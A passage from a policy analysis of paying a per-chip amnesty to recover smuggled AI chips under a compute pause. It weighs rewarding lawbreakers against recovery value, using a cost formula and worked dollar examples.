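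### Paying people who broke the law

A paid amnesty would give public money to smugglers and their customers, while honest companies might have lost business by obeying the rules. It could also encourage more smuggling if people expected another amnesty.

The government can weigh that against the chips it would recover. Suppose it pays *P* for each illegally held chip and would have found a share *d* of those chips anyway. Because some of the payments go for chips that it would have seized for free, each additional chip costs

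*P ÷ (1 − d)*

If an amnesty pays $17,000 a chip and the police would have found 25 percent of the chips anyway, it costs about $22,700 for each chip they would have missed, however many owners come forward. If the police would have found half, the cost rises to $34,000. An amnesty is therefore better value where the police are less likely to find the chips. Under a strict pause, even $34,000 might be a reasonable price for removing a chip from a secret cluster, but it would be hard to justify if monitored companies still had millions of similar chips.

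The terms can also limit the reward. Someone who had paid the smugglers' price of about $50,000 for an H100 and surrendered it for $17,000 would still lose about $33,000. The government could forgive possession without forgiving the smuggling, and cover only chips that had left lawful possession before the cutoff date. A dealer with a warehouse of chips might then refuse to come forward, because surrendering them would help prosecutors prove how he got them. To recover that stock, the government might have to offer him immunity for the smuggling as well, and perhaps pay him only what he could prove he had spent.
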